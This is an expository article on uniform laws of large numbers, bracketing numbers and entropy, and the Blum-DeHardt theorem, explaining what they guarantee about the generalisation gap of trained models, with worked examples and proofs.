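# Uniform laws of large numbers from bracketing entropy, and what they guarantee for trained models

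## Why a trained model needs a uniform law of large numbers

The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of many independent measurements approaches the expected value of a single one. Under a uniform law of large numbers, the largest error across a whole collection of such averages, all computed from the same data, shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. Statisticians proved the first uniform law in 1933 for use in estimating probability distributions. Uniform laws matter in machine learning because training searches a large collection of candidate models for one with a small average loss on the data, and the ordinary law does not cover a model chosen using the same data. A classical way to prove a uniform law is to find finitely many pairs of functions, called brackets, such that every member of the collection lies between the two functions of some pair. The logarithm of the number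 of pairs needed is the collection's bracketing entropy.

### Averages and expectations

Suppose a process generates data points with probability distribution $P$, which assigns to each set of possible data points the probability that the next point falls in it. A sample of size $n$ consists of $n$ points $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ drawn independently from $P$. A data point may be a single number, but in supervised learning it is a pair consisting of an input and its correct answer, such as an image and its label.

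Any function $f$ that turns a data point into a number has an expected value and an average:

$$P f = \mathbb{E}\, f(X), \qquad P_n f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i).$$

Here $X$ is a new data point from $P$, so $P f$ depends on the unknown distribution, while we can compute $P_n f$ from the sample. If $f$ is the indicator of a set $A$ (it equals 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere), then $P f$ is the probability of $A$ and $P_n f$ is the fraction of the sample in $A$.

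A model's loss function $f$ gives each data point a number measuring how badly the model does there. The simplest loss for a classifier is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's training loss is $P_n f$, its expected loss on new data is $P f$, and the difference $P f - P_n f$ is the generalisation gap. A classifier that errs on 2% of its training data and 9% of new data has a gap of seven percentage points. Users care about the expected loss, but developers see only the training loss, so they need a bound on the gap to relate the two. Such a bound depends on the class $\mathcal{F}$ of loss functions, one for every model that the training procedure could output, and rarely on the model's inner workings.

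### A function fixed in advance

For a single function $f$ with $P|f|$ finite, $P_n f$ converges to $P f$ with probability one as $n$ grows, by the strong law of large numbers. The probability here is over infinite sequences of data points $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, whose first $n$ terms form the sample of size $n$. The average may fail to converge to $P f$ on some sequences, but the set of all such sequences has probability zero.

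The Italian actuary and probabilist Francesco Paolo Cantelli gave the first correct and fairly general proof of the strong law of large numbers in 1917, according to Regazzini (2005), in *Probability and statistics in Italy during the First World War*. Cantelli assumed finite fourth moments, a stronger condition than the finite mean that suffices for independent draws from one distribution. He preferred to call the result the "uniform law of large numbers", but he meant uniformity over all later sample sizes for one quantity, whereas the modern term refers to uniformity over functions. Khinchine's name for it, the strong law, became standard.

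For a loss between 0 and 1 there is also a bound at each finite $n$. Hoeffding's inequality, which Balakrishnan (2019), in *Intermediate Statistics*, applies to the error rate of a fixed classifier, is

$$\Pr\big(|P_n f - P f| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp(-2nt^2).$$

The observed error rate of a fixed classifier on 10,000 data points has less than a one in a thousand chance of differing from its true error rate by two percentage points or more.

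### A function chosen after seeing the data

Training breaks the condition that these results rely on. Let $\hat f$ be the loss function of the trained model. The training loss $P_n \hat f$ is still an average of $n$ numbers $\hat f(X_i)$, but each one now depends on the entire sample, because the sample determined $\hat f$. Balakrishnan's key point is that the empirical risk of a classifier chosen from the data is not a sum of independent random variables, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. The training loss also tends to be lower than the expected loss on new data, because training picks $\hat f$ to make $P_n \hat f$ low.

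For example, suppose the input $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and a separate fair coin flip decides the label of each point. Every classifier then has an expected error rate of exactly 50%. Let classifier number $j$ output the $j$-th binary digit of $x$, and take the first 1,024 of these classifiers and ten data points. Each classifier matches all ten labels with probability 1/1,024. The binary digits of a uniform number behave like independent fair coin flips, so the probability that at least one classifier matches all ten is about 63%. A developer who keeps the best classifier will therefore usually see a training error of zero, although its expected error rate is still 50%. With 1,000 data points, the best of the 1,024 typically has a training error of about 45%.

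In that example more data eventually cures the problem. For some classes no amount of data does. The standard case has $X$ uniform on $[0,1]$ and takes as its class the indicators of all finite subsets of $[0,1]$. A finite set has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so $P f = 0$ for every $f$ in the class. Once the sample is known, however, the set $A_n = \{X_1, \ldots, X_n\}$ is itself a finite set, and every data point lies in it:

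$$P_n 1_{A_n} = 1, \qquad P\, 1_{A_n} = 0 \qquad \text{for every } n.$$

In *The Statistical Compass*, Cui (2026) presents the same construction inside the larger class of all measurable indicators and calls it a class that memorises the sample. To turn this construction into a model, suppose the correct answer is 1 at every input, and consider classifiers that output 1 on a finite list of inputs and 0 everywhere else. The classifier that lists exactly the training inputs makes no training errors, but with probability one it is wrong on the next input. The gap between its training loss of 0 and its expected loss of 1 is the largest possible at every sample size.

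The ordinary law holds for every member of this class, but the convergence is not uniform. With probability one all the data points are distinct, so at most $k$ of them ever fall in a set with $k$ elements. The set's average is therefore at most $k/n$, which tends to zero, and this is true of all finite sets simultaneously. But a set with a million elements can keep an average of 1 until the sample size passes a million, and the class has sets of every finite size. However large $n$ is, some sets in the class still have an average of 1, and a training procedure that minimises the error picks one of them.

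### The uniform deviation

A guarantee for trained models therefore has to control the slowest member of the class at each sample size. The quantity to control is the uniform deviation,

$$\|P_n - P\|_{\mathcal{F}} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |P_n f - P f|,$$

where "sup" stands for the largest value over the class, or the smallest upper bound if no member attains it. In the memorising class it equals 1 for every $n$. Its use for trained models rests on one line. If the loss function $\hat f$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, then

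$$|P \hat f - P_n \hat f| \;\le\; \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |P_n f - P f|,$$

because $\hat f$ is one of the functions over which the right-hand side takes its maximum. The argument uses nothing about how training arrived at $\hat f$. The developer may have minimised the training loss exactly, run gradient descent and stopped early, or tried settings by hand for a month. The bound also makes no use of independence between $\hat f$ and the sample, so it survives the dependence that defeated Hoeffding's inequality.

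The guarantee also requires that new data come from the same $P$ as the training data, and that $\mathcal{F}$ contain everything training could have produced, including models the developer would have switched to if the data had looked different. A developer who chooses between two network architectures after seeing results has searched the union of two classes, so $\mathcal{F}$ must contain both.

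Because the bound covers every function in the class, it describes the worst one, which training may never select. For example, always picking the empty set from the memorising class gives a gap of zero, although the uniform deviation is 1. A small uniform deviation is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small gap. This causes much of the difficulty with large neural networks, which can fit even random labels, so their uniform deviation can be large even when the trained model's gap is small. When the uniform deviation tends to zero, it also limits how much worse the model with the smallest training loss can be than the best model in the class.

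Practitioners can get a good estimate of one model's expected loss more simply, with a held-out test set. The test points played no part in training, so the finished model is a fixed function relative to them, and the ordinary law of large numbers applies to its test error. This leaves open whether a low training loss was itself good evidence of a low expected loss. It also works cleanly only once. A developer who scores many models on the same test set and keeps the best is searching again, over a smaller class.

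Searching a finite class fixed in advance does not prevent uniform convergence. The blog post *A plug-in uniform law of large numbers* notes that the supremum over finitely many averages is a maximum, and that finitely many sequences that each converge also converge uniformly. This covers the 1,024 digit classifiers. The argument fails if the class contains a classifier for every binary digit, because with probability one some digit agrees with all $n$ labels, however large $n$ is. The uniform deviation then stays at one half for every $n$, even though the class is only countably infinite.

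### Convergence with probability one and in probability

A class $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies the strong uniform law of large numbers if its uniform deviation tends to zero with probability one. Statisticians call such a class Glivenko-Cantelli for $P$, and they specify $P$ because a class can have the property under one distribution and not another. The memorising class fails under every continuous distribution. It satisfies the law under any distribution with finitely many possible values, because each member then agrees with one of finitely many sets on all of those values.

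Definitions of a uniform law differ in the kind of convergence they require. Wellner (2005), in *Empirical Processes*, requires convergence with probability one, while Duchi (2021), in *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers*, requires only convergence in probability. Cui's definition allows either. Let $\Delta_n$ be the uniform deviation at sample size $n$. Convergence in probability means that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $\Delta_n > \varepsilon$ tends to zero, with each sample size considered separately. Convergence with probability one is equivalent to requiring that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $\Delta_m \le \varepsilon$ simultaneously for all $m \ge n$ tends to one as $n$ grows. Cantelli proved the 1917 law for this second kind of convergence.

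The difference is real. Imagine a sequence of errors, independent of one another, in which the $n$-th error equals 1 with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise. It converges to zero in probability. Yet the probability that no error occurs between steps $n+1$ and $2n$ is

$$\prod_{m=n+1}^{2n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) = \frac{n}{2n} = \frac{1}{2},$$

so at every stage, however late, there is an even chance of another error before the sample doubles, and with probability one the errors never stop. For a model trained once on one dataset, convergence in probability is the relevant property. The strong version matters to someone who keeps retraining on a growing dataset and wants the gap to become small and stay small. Neither version gives a sample size at which this happens.

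### The Glivenko-Cantelli theorem

The first uniform law concerned distribution functions. For real-valued data, the distribution function $F(t) = P(X \le t)$ gives the probability of a value at or below $t$, and the empirical distribution function $F_n(t)$ gives the fraction of the sample at or below $t$. Valery Glivenko and Cantelli, in separate papers of 1933, proved that for every distribution on the real line

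$$\sup_{t \in \mathbb{R}} |F_n(t) - F(t)| \to 0 \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

In the notation above, this is the strong uniform law for the class of indicators of half-lines $(-\infty, t]$ with $t$ real. Cui points out that the supremum has a well-defined probability distribution here. Both $F_n$ and $F$ are continuous from the right, so checking rational values of $t$ is enough. Over a general infinite class, the uniform deviation may not have such a distribution, and the theory then needs outer probability.

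The ordinary law gives $F_n(t) \to F(t)$ at each separate $t$. The theorem adds that $\sup_t |F_n(t) - F(t)| \to 0$, which convergence at every point does not imply. Dudley, in *Uniform Central Limit Theorems*, gives the example of a distribution function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $-1/n$. As $n$ grows, it converges at every point to the function that jumps at 0, but between $-1/n$ and 0 the two always differ by 1. This does not happen with empirical distribution functions because, as *A plug-in uniform law of large numbers* explains, sample points stay in place as more are added, so a jump cannot move towards its limit as it does in Dudley's sequence.

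The theorem also gives a generalisation guarantee for a very simple family of models. The correct answer is still always 1, but the model now uses a threshold instead of a memorised finite list, and outputs 1 when $x \le t$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected loss is $1 - F(t)$ and its training loss is $1 - F_n(t)$. Whatever threshold a developer picks after studying the data, the gap between these losses is at most the supremum in the theorem, which goes to 0 as the sample grows. Both the thresholds and the finite lists form infinite families, so counting functions cannot distinguish the two cases.

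Searching over half-lines weakens the guarantee very little. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds the probability that the supremum exceeds $u$ by $2\exp(-2nu^2)$, the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single function chosen in advance. *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (2023) describes the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality as extending the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem with the correct speed of convergence.

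Half-lines form an ordered family, each inside the next, but most classes of loss functions have no such order. Wellner dates the need for a more general theory to the 1950s and 1960s, when statisticians turned to data in many dimensions and in spaces of functions, where the distribution function is a less natural object than the averages $P_n f$ over some class $\mathcal{F}$. Results on which classes are Glivenko-Cantelli began to appear in the 1970s, notably from Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971 and from Dudley in 1978. The proof for half-lines suggests one of these results. Dudley's version of the proof cuts the line at finitely many points and applies the ordinary strong law at each. Any other half-line then lies between two neighbouring half-lines whose averages are already known to converge.

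## Brackets, bracketing numbers and bracketing entropy

Dudley's proof places every half-line between two neighbouring half-lines from a finite list. Brackets extend this idea to general functions. A bracket is the set of functions that lie between a lower function and an upper function, and the bracketing number of a class is the smallest number of brackets of a given size needed to cover it.

### Brackets and their size

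For two functions $l \le u$, the bracket $[l,u]$ is the set of all functions $f$ with $l(x) \le f(x) \le u(x)$ at every point $x$. Expectations and averages both preserve order, so every $f$ in the bracket satisfies

$$P l \le P f \le P u, \qquad P_n l \le P_n f \le P_n u.$$

The second chain holds on every sample, including the one from which training chose $f$.

The trap is only useful if $l$ and $u$ are close together. The size of a bracket is a norm of $u - l$, usually one of these three:

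$$\|u-l\|_{L_1(P)} = P(u-l), \qquad \|u-l\|_{L_2(P)} = \sqrt{P(u-l)^2}, \qquad \|u-l\|_\infty = \sup_x\,\big(u(x)-l(x)\big).$$

An $\varepsilon$-bracket is a bracket of size at most $\varepsilon$. The bracketing number $N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{F}, \|\cdot\|)$ is the smallest number of $\varepsilon$-brackets that together contain the class $\mathcal{F}$, and it is infinite if no finite collection does. Its natural logarithm is the bracketing entropy. The brackets may overlap, and they may contain functions outside $\mathcal{F}$.

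The size of a bracket depends on the norm. If $u - l$ equals 1 on a set of probability 0.01 and 0 elsewhere, the bracket has size 0.01 in $L_1(P)$, 0.1 in $L_2(P)$ and 1 in the sup norm. The three sizes always come in this order, from smallest to largest. A class therefore needs at least as many $\varepsilon$-brackets in $L_2(P)$ as in $L_1(P)$ (Segers, 2020, *Empirical Processes with Applications in Statistics*), and at least as many in the sup norm as in $L_2(P)$. The uniform law of large numbers needs only $L_1(P)$ brackets.

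The endpoints $l$ and $u$ need not belong to $\mathcal{F}$, so a proof can use whatever functions are convenient. For instance, Bibaut and van der Laan (2019), in *Fast rates for empirical risk minimization over càdlàg functions*, allow lower endpoints that are negative in places, although the distribution functions they bracket are never negative. The endpoints must, however, have finite norm. In $L_1(P)$ this means that $P|l|$ and $P|u|$ are finite, so the ordinary law of large numbers applies to them.

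The absolute-error loss $f_t(x) = |x - t|$, for a model that always predicts the number $t$, shows the difference this condition makes. If $t$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $s$, then $f_t$ lies in the bracket $[f_s - \varepsilon/2,\; f_s + \varepsilon/2]$, which has size $\varepsilon$ in all three norms. When $t$ ranges over an interval of length 2, 200 such brackets are enough at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But if $X$ has no finite mean, the endpoints are not integrable, so these brackets are not allowed, however narrow they are. *Empirical Processes: Glivenko-Cantelli Theorems* (Banerjee, 2010) avoids this problem by subtracting $|x - a|$ for a fixed $a$ in the interval. The functions $|x-t| - |x-a|$ are bounded by $|t - a|$, so their brackets are integrable under every distribution, and the subtraction leaves the difference in loss between any two predictions unchanged.

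### Counting brackets for thresholds

Let $X$ have a continuous distribution on the line and take the class of threshold indicators $1\{x \le t\}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, choose cut points $t_1 < \dots < t_{99}$ so that $X$ falls at or below $t_i$ with probability $i/100$, and set $t_0 = -\infty$ and $t_{100} = \infty$. The brackets

$$\big[\,1\{x \le t_{i-1}\},\; 1\{x \le t_i\}\,\big], \qquad i = 1, \dots, 100,$$

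contain every threshold indicator. In each one, $u - l$ is the indicator of the interval from $t_{i-1}$ to $t_i$, which has probability 0.01. If $X$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the threshold 0.374 lies in the bracket between 0.37 and 0.38. With 1,000 data points, about ten fall between those two cut points, so the two ends of the bracket fix the empirical distribution function at 0.374 to within about 0.01.

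No smaller collection of brackets works. If a bracket contains the indicators for two thresholds $s < t$, then $u - l \ge 1$ on the interval between them, so that interval has probability at most $\varepsilon$. Each bracket therefore covers at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range of $F(t)$, and the bracketing number in $L_1(P)$ is exactly $1/\varepsilon$, rounded up to a whole number. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bracketing entropy is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

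In $L_2(P)$, each interval can have probability at most $\varepsilon^2$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the count rises to 10,000 and the entropy to 9.2. In the sup norm, the bracketing number is infinite for every $\varepsilon < 1$, because two different threshold indicators differ by 1 somewhere, so a bracket narrower than 1 can hold only one of them.

Banerjee remarks that continuity was crucial to the construction. Suppose that $X$ equals 0 with probability 0.3 and is otherwise uniform on $[0,1]$. One of the intervals $(t_{i-1}, t_i]$ must contain 0, and its bracket then has size at least 0.3, however fine the grid. The cure is to put a cut point at 0 and to change the upper endpoints to open half-lines:

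$$\big[\,1\{x \le t_{i-1}\},\; 1\{x < t_i\}\,\big].$$

This bracket contains every threshold $t$ with $t_{i-1} \le t < t_i$, and its size is the probability strictly between the two cut points, which leaves out any atom at either end. The construction relies on the freedom to choose endpoints outside the class, because the functions $1\{x < t_i\}$ are not of the form $1\{x \le t\}$. In the example, one bracket of size zero contains all thresholds below 0 and 70 more of size 0.01 cover the rest, so the atom reduces the count from 100 to 71.

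The same construction works for every distribution on the line. Let $t_i$ be the smallest $t$ with $F(t) \ge i\varepsilon$. The probability strictly below $t_i$ is at most $i\varepsilon$, and the probability at or below $t_{i-1}$ is at least $(i-1)\varepsilon$, so the probability strictly between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Hence $\lceil 1/\varepsilon \rceil$ brackets suffice.

### Covering numbers

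Balls can also cover a class. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a function $g$ is the set of all $f$ with $\|f - g\| \le \varepsilon$, and the covering number $N(\varepsilon, \mathcal{F}, \|\cdot\|)$ is the smallest number of these balls needed to cover $\mathcal{F}$. The centres, like the endpoints of brackets, need not belong to the class.

Every bracket fits inside a ball. If $f$ lies in the $\varepsilon$-bracket $[l,u]$, then $0 \le f - l \le u - l$ at every point. Each of the three norms gives a larger value to a function that is larger in absolute value everywhere, so $\|f - l\| \le \|u - l\| \le \varepsilon$, and the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $l$ contains the bracket. Van der Vaart (2009), in *Entropy Methods in Statistics*, halves the radius by moving the centre to the midpoint $m = (l+u)/2$:

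$$-\frac{u-l}{2} \;\le\; f - m \;\le\; \frac{u-l}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|f - m\| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Replacing every bracket by the ball around its midpoint gives

$$N(\varepsilon/2, \mathcal{F}, \|\cdot\|) \;\le\; N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{F}, \|\cdot\|).$$

In the sup norm the reverse inequality holds as well. If $|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon/2$ at every $x$, then $f$ lies in the bracket $[g - \varepsilon/2,\; g + \varepsilon/2]$, which has width $\varepsilon$. The two numbers are therefore equal:

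$$N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{F}, \|\cdot\|_\infty) = N(\varepsilon/2, \mathcal{F}, \|\cdot\|_\infty).$$

A bracket of size $\varepsilon$ in the sup norm has size at most $\varepsilon$ in $L_1(P)$ and $L_2(P)$, whatever $P$ is. Many bracketing numbers are therefore bounded by covering the class with sup-norm balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ and replacing each centre $f$ with the bracket $[f-\varepsilon/2,\, f+\varepsilon/2]$.

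In $L_1(P)$ there is no such converse, because a ball limits only the average distance between $f$ and its centre $g$ under $P$, while the training loss depends on the values of $f$ at the sample points. For a bracket, the difference on the sample satisfies

$$|P_n f - P_n l| \;\le\; P_n(u - l),$$

and the right-hand side is the average of one fixed function. By the ordinary law of large numbers it approaches $P(u-l) \le \varepsilon$, for all functions in the bracket at once. For a ball, the corresponding bound is $P_n|f - g|$, which involves a different function for every $f$. Showing that all these averages are small together would require a uniform law for the functions $|f - g|$, which is the kind of result the cover was meant to prove.

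### One ball and infinitely many brackets

This gap is as wide as possible for the memorising class, the indicators of finite subsets of $[0,1]$. Under any distribution $P$ without atoms, every member of the class is at $L_1(P)$ distance zero from the constant function 0, so the covering number is 1 at every radius.

The bracketing number at any $\varepsilon < 1$ is infinite. To see why, suppose that finitely many brackets $[l_1,u_1], \dots, [l_N,u_N]$ contain the class.

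1. At least one of these brackets, say $[l_i, u_i]$, has the property that every finite set $A$ has a finite superset $B$ whose indicator lies in the bracket. Otherwise each bracket $j$ would have a finite set $A_j$ with no superset in it, and the union of $A_1, \dots, A_N$, which is itself finite, would lie in none of the brackets.
2. Take any point $x$ and let $A = \{x\}$. The bracket contains the indicator of some $B$ that includes $x$, so $u_i(x) \ge 1$. This is true of every $x$.
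3. Take any one indicator $1_B$ in the bracket. Outside $B$ it equals 0, so $l_i \le 0$ there, and $B$ has probability zero.

Steps 2 and 3 give $P(u_i - l_i) \ge 1$, so at least one bracket in any finite cover has size 1 or more. The single bracket between the constants 0 and 1 suffices at $\varepsilon = 1$, but any smaller $\varepsilon$ requires infinitely many brackets.

Van Handel (2010), in *The Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Property*, uses this class to show that finite covering numbers under every distribution do not guarantee the uniform law. He also shows that bracketing numbers can be much larger than covering numbers even when both are finite. A class of sets has Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension two if it can pick out all four subsets of some pair of points but never all eight subsets of a triple. The covering numbers of such a class grow at most like a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with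 the same bound for every distribution. Van Handel constructs a countable class of sets of natural numbers with this dimension. For any growth rate chosen in advance, some distribution makes its bracketing numbers grow at least that fast as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Covering numbers can still prove uniform laws, but balls under $P$ don't control the functions on the sample. The proofs therefore have to measure the balls under the sample's own distribution $P_n$, or bound the covering numbers simultaneously under all distributions with finitely many possible values, which include every $P_n$. The memorising class has no such bound, since its members produce all $2^n$ patterns of 0 and 1 on $n$ distinct sample points. Bracketing numbers depend only on $P$, so van der Vaart and Wellner (2010), in *A Local Maximal Inequality under Uniform Entropy*, describe the complexity measures built from the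 two counts as incomparable in general, meaning that either may be smaller.

### How fast bracketing entropy grows

For thresholds the bracketing number grows like $1/\varepsilon$, so the entropy grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For richer classes the entropy grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Such results come from approximation theory, and some hold uniformly over the underlying distribution (van der Vaart and Wellner, 1996, *Bracketing Numbers*). The table gives upper bounds up to constant factors. The $L_r(Q)$ norm is $(Q|f|^r)^{1/r}$ for a distribution $Q$ and $r \ge 1$.

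| Class | Norm | Bracketing entropy at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ parameters, each function changing smoothly with them | $L_2(P)$ | $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Monotone functions from the line to $[0,1]$ | $L_r(Q)$, any $Q$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Functions on the line with limit 0 at $-\infty$ and total variation at most 1 | $L_r(Q)$, any $Q$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Distribution functions in $d$ dimensions | $L_r(Q)$, any $Q$ | $(1/\varepsilon)\,(\log(1/\varepsilon))^d$ |
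| Functions from $[0,1]^d$ to $[0,1]$, monotone in each variable | $L_r$, uniform distribution | $(1/\varepsilon)^{\max(d,\,(d-1)r)}$, with a logarithmic factor if $(d-1)r = d$ |
| Functions with $\alpha$ bounded derivatives on a bounded convex set in $d$ dimensions | sup norm | $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/\alpha}$ |

A short count explains the rate for monotone functions. Let $f$ be non-decreasing with values in $[0,1]$ and let $P$ be continuous. Cut the line into $m$ cells of probability $1/m$, and round $f$ down to a multiple of $1/m$ at each cut point, writing the result as $r_i/m$. On the cell between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$, the function lies between $r_{i-1}/m$ and $(r_i+1)/m$. The bracket formed from these steps has $L_1(P)$ size

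$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{r_i - r_{i-1} + 1}{m} \;\le\; \frac{m + m}{m^2} = \frac{2}{m}.$$

The bracket depends only on the non-decreasing sequence $r_0 \le r_1 \le \dots \le r_m$ of whole numbers between 0 and $m$, and there are $\binom{2m+1}{m} \le 4^m$ such sequences. The bracketing entropy at $\varepsilon = 2/m$ is therefore at most $m\log 4 = (2\log 4)/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this bound is about 277, compared with 4.6 for the thresholds, which are also monotone (non-increasing).

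Equal cells are too crude for $L_2(P)$. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 inside one cell forces a bracket of height 1 on that cell. The bracket's $L_2(P)$ size is then at least $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the count gives only $(1/\varepsilon)^2$. A better proof lets the grid depend on the function, repeatedly halving intervals where the function's rise and the interval's length are together large. Song and Wellner (2008), in *How many distribution functions are there?*, credit the one-dimensional result to van de Geer, who adapted methods of Birman and Solomjak, and extend the construction to distribution functions in $d$ dimensions.

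The total variation of a function $g$ on the line is the supremum of $\sum_i |g(z_{i+1}) - g(z_i)|$ over finite increasing sequences of points $z_i$. A function with total variation at most 1 and limit 0 at $-\infty$ is the difference $a - b$ of two non-decreasing functions with values in $[0,1]$. If $a$ lies in $[l_1,u_1]$ and $b$ in $[l_2,u_2]$, then $a - b$ lies in $[l_1 - u_2,\; u_1 - l_2]$, whose size is at most the sum of the two sizes, so the entropy is still of order $1/\varepsilon$. Song and Wellner use the same decomposition in $d$ dimensions for functions of bounded Hardy-Krause variation, a version of total variation that also limits how a function changes across rectangles. For distributions comparable to the uniform one, Bibaut and van der Laan use a bound with the logarithm raised to the power $2(d-1)$ instead of $d$. In both bounds the dimension affects only the logarithm.

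Monotonicity in each variable separately is a much weaker restriction in several dimensions. Gao and Wellner (2008), in *Entropy Estimate For High Dimensional Monotonic Functions*, prove a lower bound of the same order as the upper bound in the table, apart from the logarithmic factor. They divide $[0,1]^d$ into $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ small cubes and give each cube a level that rises with its coordinates. The levels are far enough apart that each cube's value can move slightly up or down independently without breaking monotonicity. This gives one binary choice per cube, or 10,000 choices for $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Distribution functions do not have this freedom, because they must assign a non-negative probability to every rectangle.

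Dimension increases the entropy of smooth classes most. The case $\alpha = 1$ includes the functions from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ that change by at most $|x-y|$ between $x$ and $y$. On a grid of spacing $\delta$, the value of such a function $f$, rounded down to a multiple of $\delta$, moves by at most one step between neighboring grid points, so there are three choices at each of about $1/\delta$ points. These choices determine $f$ to within a band of width $3\delta$, and the entropy is of order $1/\delta$. In $d$ dimensions the grid has about $(1/\delta)^d$ cells, which is ten billion for $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$. With more derivatives, polynomials can replace the constant steps, and the cells can be larger. Cells of side $\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}$ are then small enough, and their number falls to $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/\alpha}$, the rate that van der Vaart gives. For bounded convex functions on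 a fixed simple polytope, *Bracketing numbers of convex and $m$-monotone functions on polytopes* (2015) establishes the order $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ in $L_r$ norms, the same as for functions with two bounded derivatives.

Some infinite-dimensional classes have entropy that grows more slowly than any power of $1/\varepsilon$. One example is the class of mixtures of normal densities whose means lie in a fixed interval and whose standard deviations lie between two positive limits. Van der Vaart bounds its entropy by a multiple of $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$, because every mixture in the class can be approximated to the required accuracy by one with on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ components.

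A $d$-parameter class has entropy of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ because the unit ball in $d$-dimensional parameter space has a covering number between $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ and $(3/\varepsilon)^d$, and nearby parameters give nearby functions. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds about $0.7d$ to this entropy, doubles the bound for monotone functions, and multiplies the bound for functions of ten variables with one bounded derivative by 1,024. The parametric class therefore has the smallest bound of the three when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but how small depends on $d$. Ignoring constants, $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a million parameters exceeds $1/\varepsilon$ until $\varepsilon$ falls to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so at any practical bracket width a network with a million weights has a larger entropy bound than the class of all monotone functions.

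## The strong uniform law and the integrable envelope

A class satisfies the strong uniform law whenever its bracketing numbers in $L_1(P)$ are finite for every $\varepsilon > 0$, however fast they grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The growth rate of the bracketing entropy affects how fast averages converge.

### The Blum-DeHardt theorem

Suppose that a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions satisfies

$$N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{F}, L_1(P)) < \infty \qquad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

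Then $\|P_n - P\|_{\mathcal{F}} \to 0$ with probability one.

J. R. Blum proved this for classes of sets in 1955, and J. DeHardt extended it to uniformly bounded classes of functions in 1971. The same proof works for unbounded functions if the endpoints of the brackets are integrable. Textbooks often cite later authors instead. Cui, for example, cites Dudley (1978), Pollard (1984) and Kosorok (2008). Van der Vaart and Wellner (1996) prove two uniform laws in *Glivenko-Cantelli Theorems* and describe this one as the simpler.

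The condition allows far more brackets than any dataset has points. The count for monotone functions in the previous section gave up to about $10^{120}$ brackets at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the theorem still applies. It also applies to van Handel's class of sets under the distributions that make its bracketing numbers grow arbitrarily fast.

### The proof

1. **Choose the brackets.** Fix $\varepsilon > 0$ and take $\varepsilon$-brackets $[l_1,u_1], \dots, [l_K,u_K]$ that together contain $\mathcal{F}$. They depend on $P$ and $\varepsilon$ but not on the sample.

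2. **Trap the deviation.** Every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ lies in some bracket $[l_j,u_j]$, so $P_n f \le P_n u_j$ and $P f \ge P l_j$. Hence

$$P_n f - P f \;\le\; P_n u_j - P l_j \;=\; (P_n u_j - P u_j) + P(u_j - l_j) \;\le\; (P_n u_j - P u_j) + \varepsilon.$$

In the same way, $P_n f - P f \ge (P_n l_j - P l_j) - \varepsilon$. Let $D_n(\varepsilon)$ be the largest value of $|P_n g - P g|$ over the $2K$ endpoints $g$. Then, on every sample,

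$$\|P_n - P\|_{\mathcal{F}} \;\le\; D_n(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon.$$

3. **Apply the ordinary strong law.** Each endpoint is a fixed integrable function, so its average converges to its expected value except on an event of probability zero. The union of $2K$ such events still has probability zero. Outside it $D_n(\varepsilon) \to 0$, so the uniform deviation eventually stays below $2\varepsilon$.

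4. **Let $\varepsilon$ go to zero.** The exceptional event in step 3 depends on $\varepsilon$, and a union of uncountably many events of probability zero can have positive probability. The proof therefore uses only $\varepsilon = 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$, which gives a countable union, again of probability zero. Outside this union the uniform deviation eventually stays below $2/m$ for every whole number $m$, so it tends to zero.

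For thresholds at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the endpoints are the indicators at the 99 cut points and the constants 0 and 1, whose sample averages always equal their expectations. If the empirical distribution function is within 0.02 of the true distribution function at the 99 cut points, it is within 0.03 at every real number. The proof uses probability only in step 3, where it applies the law of large numbers to each endpoint. If that law holds only in probability, so does the conclusion. Omelka (2025) points out in *Empirical processes* that the argument also covers dependent data for which the strong law holds, which a later section discusses.

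### The step that fails for balls

With $L_1(P)$ balls in place of brackets, steps 1, 3 and 4 would still work, but step 2 would fail. As the previous section explained, a ball around $g$ bounds $|P_n f - P_n g|$ only by $P_n|f-g|$, the average of a function that changes with $f$. In the memorising class, every ball around $g = 0$ contains the whole class, but if $f$ is the indicator of the sample, then $P_n f - P_n g = 1$ for every $n$.

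### When the supremum has no probability distribution

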